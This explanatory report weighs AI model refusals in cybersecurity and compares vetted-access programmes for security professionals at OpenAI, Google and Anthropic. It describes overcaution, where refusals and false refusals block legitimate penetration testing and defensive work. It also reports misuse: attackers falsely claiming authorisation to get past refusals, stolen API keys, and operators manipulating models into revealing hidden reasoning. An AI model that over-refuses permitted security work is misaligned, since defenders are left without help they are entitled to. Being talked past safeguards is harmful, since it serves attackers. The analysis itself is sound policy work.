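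Uren believes that the hacker in Addis Ababa could now automate as much with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model. He may be right, but he cites no test. He also writes that open-weight models speed up the work of expert users but cannot yet run a fully automated campaign on request. The hacker was not an expert and relied on Claude for what he did not know. Schneier goes further and claims that smaller open models, especially in groups, are "just as good as the frontier models". The Kimi K2.5 evaluation contradicts that claim for finding and exploiting flaws.

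Some criminals clearly think the best closed models are worth the effort of getting access. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking group that attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The group's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and it tried more than a dozen routes without success. Other groups steal the keys that customers use to connect to Claude. These thefts are weaker evidence that closed models are more capable than open ones, because a stolen key also gives the thief free computing power and hides the activity behind the owner's account.

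In the period up to August 2026, Anthropic found malicious cyber activity on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, but none on Fable or Mythos models. Fable's strict classifiers may have driven attackers away, or the older models may have been good enough. Fable 5 had also been available for only about two months. The classifiers probably kept some attackers from the strongest model without stopping their attacks.

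A closed model's lead of a few months over open-weight models helps only if defenders use it. If the closed model can find flaws six months before open-weight models can, software makers have six months to find and fix them first. That time doesn't help if safeguards stop them from using the model, or if their customers take more than six months to install the fixes. Rivals may also shorten the lead by copying the closed model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes operators who manipulated OpenAI's models into revealing their hidden reasoning, which others can use to train models with similar abilities.

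### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Google argues that defenders can stay ahead by using AI first. It has built Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown software flaws, and CodeMender, which repairs them. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first time the company found an attacker with a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about) that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google says its discovery may have prevented this. This is only one case, but Saxe's argument about defenders' greater resources gives a more general reason for optimism.

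The pessimists point out that after a flaw is found, someone has to write a patch and every organisation that runs the software has to install it. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, believe AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks. Anthropic's Russian espionage case suggests a similar problem. Defenders used to slow a group down by learning to recognise its malware, but agents that rebuild the malware automatically could make that advantage very brief.

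Attackers also need only one flaw that defenders have missed. Suppose a company's software has 100 flaws, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one and can exploit any it finds before the company fixes it. If the company fixes 90% of the flaws in time, the attacker's chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.1)^100, or 63%. If it fixes 99%, the chance falls to about 10%.

Now suppose AI models refuse to write exploits, and without this help the attacker can exploit only one in ten of the flaws found. The company's penetration testers also lose this help and can no longer prove which flaws are urgent, so the company fixes only 80% of the flaws in time.

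| Situation | Flaws fixed in time | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 90% | 63% |
| Refusals, and the attacker has no substitute | 80% | 18% |
| Refusals, and the attacker has an equally good substitute | 80% | 87% |

The figures are invented and assume that the flaws are independent, but the direction of the result does not depend on the exact numbers. Refusing to write exploits can help a great deal when attackers have no alternative, but it makes security worse when they have one, because the refusal then hinders only defenders.

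Optimists and pessimists both have reason to support letting defenders search their own code for flaws. Optimists expect defenders to fix the flaws they find before attackers can exploit them. Pessimists may worry that flaws will be found faster than anyone can patch them, but refusals can't stop attackers from doing the same search with open-weight models. Anthropic's current rules on searching source code are consistent with letting defenders do this.

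Supporters and critics of refusals disagree more about exploits. If defenders usually patch first, an exploit written later has few targets left, and the model should help testers decide what to fix. If patching is slow, an exploit for a known flaw can work against thousands of machines for months, and refusing to write it protects their owners in the meantime. This case for refusing is strong for exploits that only the best closed models can write, but weak for the many simpler ones that downloadable models can already produce and that penetration testers most often need.

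Much of the recorded misuse would be unaffected even if models refused every request for an exploit. Most of the data-theft intrusions that Anthropic attributes to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion group, began with compromised passwords or access keys. Once inside, the attackers used AI to understand unfamiliar systems, find valuable data and copy it. Anthropic considers the spread of AI across all stages of an attack a more pronounced risk than the mass production of exploits.

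## Vetted access for security professionals

Testers and attackers send the same requests, so AI companies have begun to check who is asking and loosen safeguards for people who pass.

### Why a typed claim settles little

It would be cheaper to take users at their word when they say that a system's owner has authorised the work. How much that claim is worth depends on how often each kind of user makes it:

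odds after the claim = odds before the claim × (share of malicious users who make it ÷ share of legitimate users who make it)

Suppose that one malicious user asks for an exploit for every 100 legitimate users who do. The percentages in this table are invented.

| What the company knows | True of malicious users | True of legitimate users | Odds that the user is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the request | 100% | 100% | 1:100 |
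| User claims authorisation, attackers equally likely to | 60% | 60% | 1:100 |
| User claims authorisation, attackers more likely to | 80% | 40% | 1:50 |
| User has passed a check | 1% | 50% | 1:5,000 |
| User has not passed a check | 99% | 50% | About 1:50 |

Anyone can type "I am authorised", so attackers will claim it whenever it helps, as GTG-1002's operators and the hacker in Addis Ababa did. If attackers make the claim more often than honest users, it is evidence against the person making it. That may be why students who mentioned authorisation in Scale AI's study got more refusals.

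A passport check or a testing accreditation is much harder to fake, and in this example passing one cuts the odds that a user is malicious by a factor of 50. Once half of the legitimate users have passed, the remaining users are about twice as likely to be malicious, and blocking all of them turns away only half as many legitimate people. A company with a good vetting programme therefore has more reason to be strict with unvetted users, including honest testers who can't get vetted.

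Even a perfect identity check establishes only who the tester is, not whether the owner of a particular system has agreed to a test. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. That confirmation is still only a claim, but the organisation making it has identified itself and can lose its access.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company conceded that restrictions had made good-faith work harder. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, while teams that needed more access had to join an invitation-only programme.

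In April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. At first, only vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers could use it.

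OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how access levels differ, using a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw. For a vetted user, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, then in limited preview, built a tool for attacking the live site and tested it on a local copy. OpenAI said this model was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, with little extra ability.

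The programme is now part of the Daybreak product suite and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development, and only organisations can apply for it. According to OpenAI's terms at the end of November, Blue users get no reduction in refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol unless their organisation also has Red. A verified individual who wants fewer refusals has to use an older model, such as GPT-6 Sol. The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval in addition to Red.

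Google gives only organisations access to its security models. In July it gave governments and trusted partners a security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, without publishing selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). In September it launched the Fairwind Program with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and more than 650 partners. Flynn (2026), Google's security vice president, writes in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms get priority.

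Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page says Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical operations. Partners may use the model for authorised attack simulations, but only their internal security, incident response and penetration testing teams may access it. Other Google Cloud customers can use CodeMender with Google's public models to repair their code.

### Anthropic's path from Glasswing to three tiers

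Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it gave roughly 50 organisations its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Very few organisations are that important, but Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such abilities.

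Vetted security teams outside Glasswing could join the Cyber Verification Program, which at first loosened safeguards only on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described a product through which customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches. Customers never prompt the model, so they can't ask it for an exploit. The product is useful for a software company, but much less so for a penetration tester who needs the exploit.

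On 6 October Anthropic relaunched the verification programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Red Team Access permits the penetration testing that Anthropic's July rules had blocked. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* help page as it stood in early December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques |
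| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Proof of security testing work, such as an accreditation | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks the middle tier blocks |
| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's access covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target wait | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None set |

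Every tier still bans denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, extortion and any request with a stated malicious purpose. By default, Anthropic keeps the data of everyone in the programme to monitor for misuse.

### A hospital, a testing firm and a freelancer

Incident responders at a group of hospitals, for example, would need Defense Access. To apply, the group submits its registration details, describes its security work and confirms that staff log in with multi-factor authentication. From 15 December, the login method must also resist phishing. The two-day target is reasonable for a planned application, but the intruders at Hugging Face did their damage over a weekend, so the hospitals should apply before they have an emergency.

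An accredited penetration testing firm needs Red Team Access. An accreditation from CREST, an industry body that certifies security testers, is enough evidence of the firm's work. The firm must also confirm that it runs background checks, controls its testers' devices and restricts their outbound network traffic. While waiting for a decision, it can use Defense Access if it qualifies.

The first approval covers only work on the firm's own systems, but nearly all of a testing firm's work is for clients. Client work needs a second approval, which takes about a week. The firm's staff must operate the model themselves, and clients may receive only finished results that staff have reviewed. A firm that serves clients without the second approval can be removed from the programme.

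A freelance penetration tester can get Defense Access in about two days by showing a passport and possibly taking a live selfie. That allows malware analysis and independent bug bounty research, but not authorised penetration testing, which needs Red Team Access even if the freelancer has a signed contract from a client. The client can't apply on the freelancer's behalf either, because Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply.

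Forming a company might help a freelancer. A small firm without an accreditation normally needs a year-old business registration, at least two testers with offensive security certifications, public information about its services and recent evidence of client work. A one-person company can't meet the two-tester requirement, but Anthropic also accepts a recent credit, in the firm's own name, for a flaw in the public CVE catalogue. A freelancer whose company has such a credit may therefore meet the written criteria, though Anthropic doesn't guarantee approval and the company would still have to meet the security requirements.

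OpenAI also excludes individuals from its penetration testing tier. Its lower tier may still be more useful to a freelancer, since a vetted user in the React example got a working exploit for a published flaw.

### Objections to vetting

Many security researchers are reluctant to hand identity documents to an AI company, and the checks take time. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI uses the identity company Persona to examine a government ID, along with signals such as the health of the user's device. Individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key. The process can be quick. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the German blogger van de Meer (2026) describes completing Anthropic's earlier, single-level verification the same day that Opus 5.5's safeguards interrupted a coding session in September. But after a fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from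 the affected individual accounts and told their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of success. Its support staff can't override a denial or explain the checks behind it.

Losing confidentiality is a more serious problem for penetration testers, because their conversations with a model may describe a client's unpatched flaws. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. The argument for the monitoring is that companies need records to notice an attack split into harmless-looking requests, or an approved account that starts behaving differently.

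Some organisations can use Anthropic's programme without data retention, but the exemption covers internal use, so a testing firm apparently can't rely on it for client work. Keeping the records in the customer's own cloud would remove much of the objection to retention, but Anthropic had not made this option generally available as of early December.

Approved users can still be blocked, as both companies warn. OpenAI distinguishes between a safety system that stops or reroutes a request and a model that declines by itself. Some of these blocks are sensible because approval for penetration testing doesn't cover extortion. Neither company's terms include a false refusal rate for vetted users, so a firm can't tell in advance how much approval will help. It would have to compare results on its own typical tasks before and after approval.

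Small firms and foreign organisations face greater obstacles. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risks that someone could divert the model's abilities or that a government could compel access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. These risks are real, but a tester may have no control over the laws where they work.

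Anthropic has responded partly by offering other kinds of help. In October Anthropic (2026) launched free scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to defenders of power, water and transport systems. This helps under-resourced defenders fix more flaws, but it doesn't give small testing firms the exploits they need to compete with large ones.

Critics can also ask why private companies should decide who counts as a defender. OpenAI itself wrote in April that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria. Yet under its current terms, it also considers an applicant's ability "to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves a lot to its judgement. Anthropic relies on outside accreditations, which is better in this respect because a firm can find out what it needs and earn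 it elsewhere. But Anthropic can still withdraw access at its sole discretion. An independent appeals process would be a modest improvement, and it wouldn't require either company to admit everyone.

Finally, attackers can steal an approved account, or an approved user can misuse one. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Request Daybreak Access* form that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Criminals already steal ordinary Claude API keys, and a key that allows exploit development is worth more to them. Physical security keys, short-lived credentials and limits on the number of users make theft harder, and keeping records helps the company detect it.

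OpenAI also makes non-government customers cover third-party claims, without the usual limits on liability, when someone uses their approved credentials in breach of its terms. This gives customers a strong incentive to protect their accounts, but claims from a single credential theft could bankrupt a small firm.

### What governments want

The US government wants more defenders to have strong models and also wants a say in who gets the strongest. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told officials to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. The tools would include, where appropriate, "covered frontier models", whose cyber abilities pass a threshold the government sets through classified tests.

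The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. It states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing. But ten days later, the government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When it lifted them, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to US organisations that the federal government had approved, according to Newsday. The US government still helps review every new application for Anthropic's Specialized Access. Officials therefore already help decide which defenders can use the most powerful tools, even without a licensing law.

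Government testers also examine the models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that assessments under the order may build on existing work by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency. OpenAI reported in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute to evaluate its cyber abilities and safeguards. Such tests can help a government judge how much harm a stolen account could do, but not whether a vetting programme has admitted the right people.

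On 22 June the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) urged organisations to adopt AI because their adversaries already had. They recommended it for finding vulnerabilities, improving software, monitoring for unusual behaviour and responding to incidents. A company can do most of this with a general model or Anthropic's Defense Access, so the advice supports broad defensive access more than unrestricted exploit writing.

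CyberScoop reported that the agencies also expected advanced hacking abilities to become widely available within the year despite AI companies' restrictions. If vetting gives defenders only a few months' lead, waiting more than two weeks for Red Team Access uses up a significant part of it.
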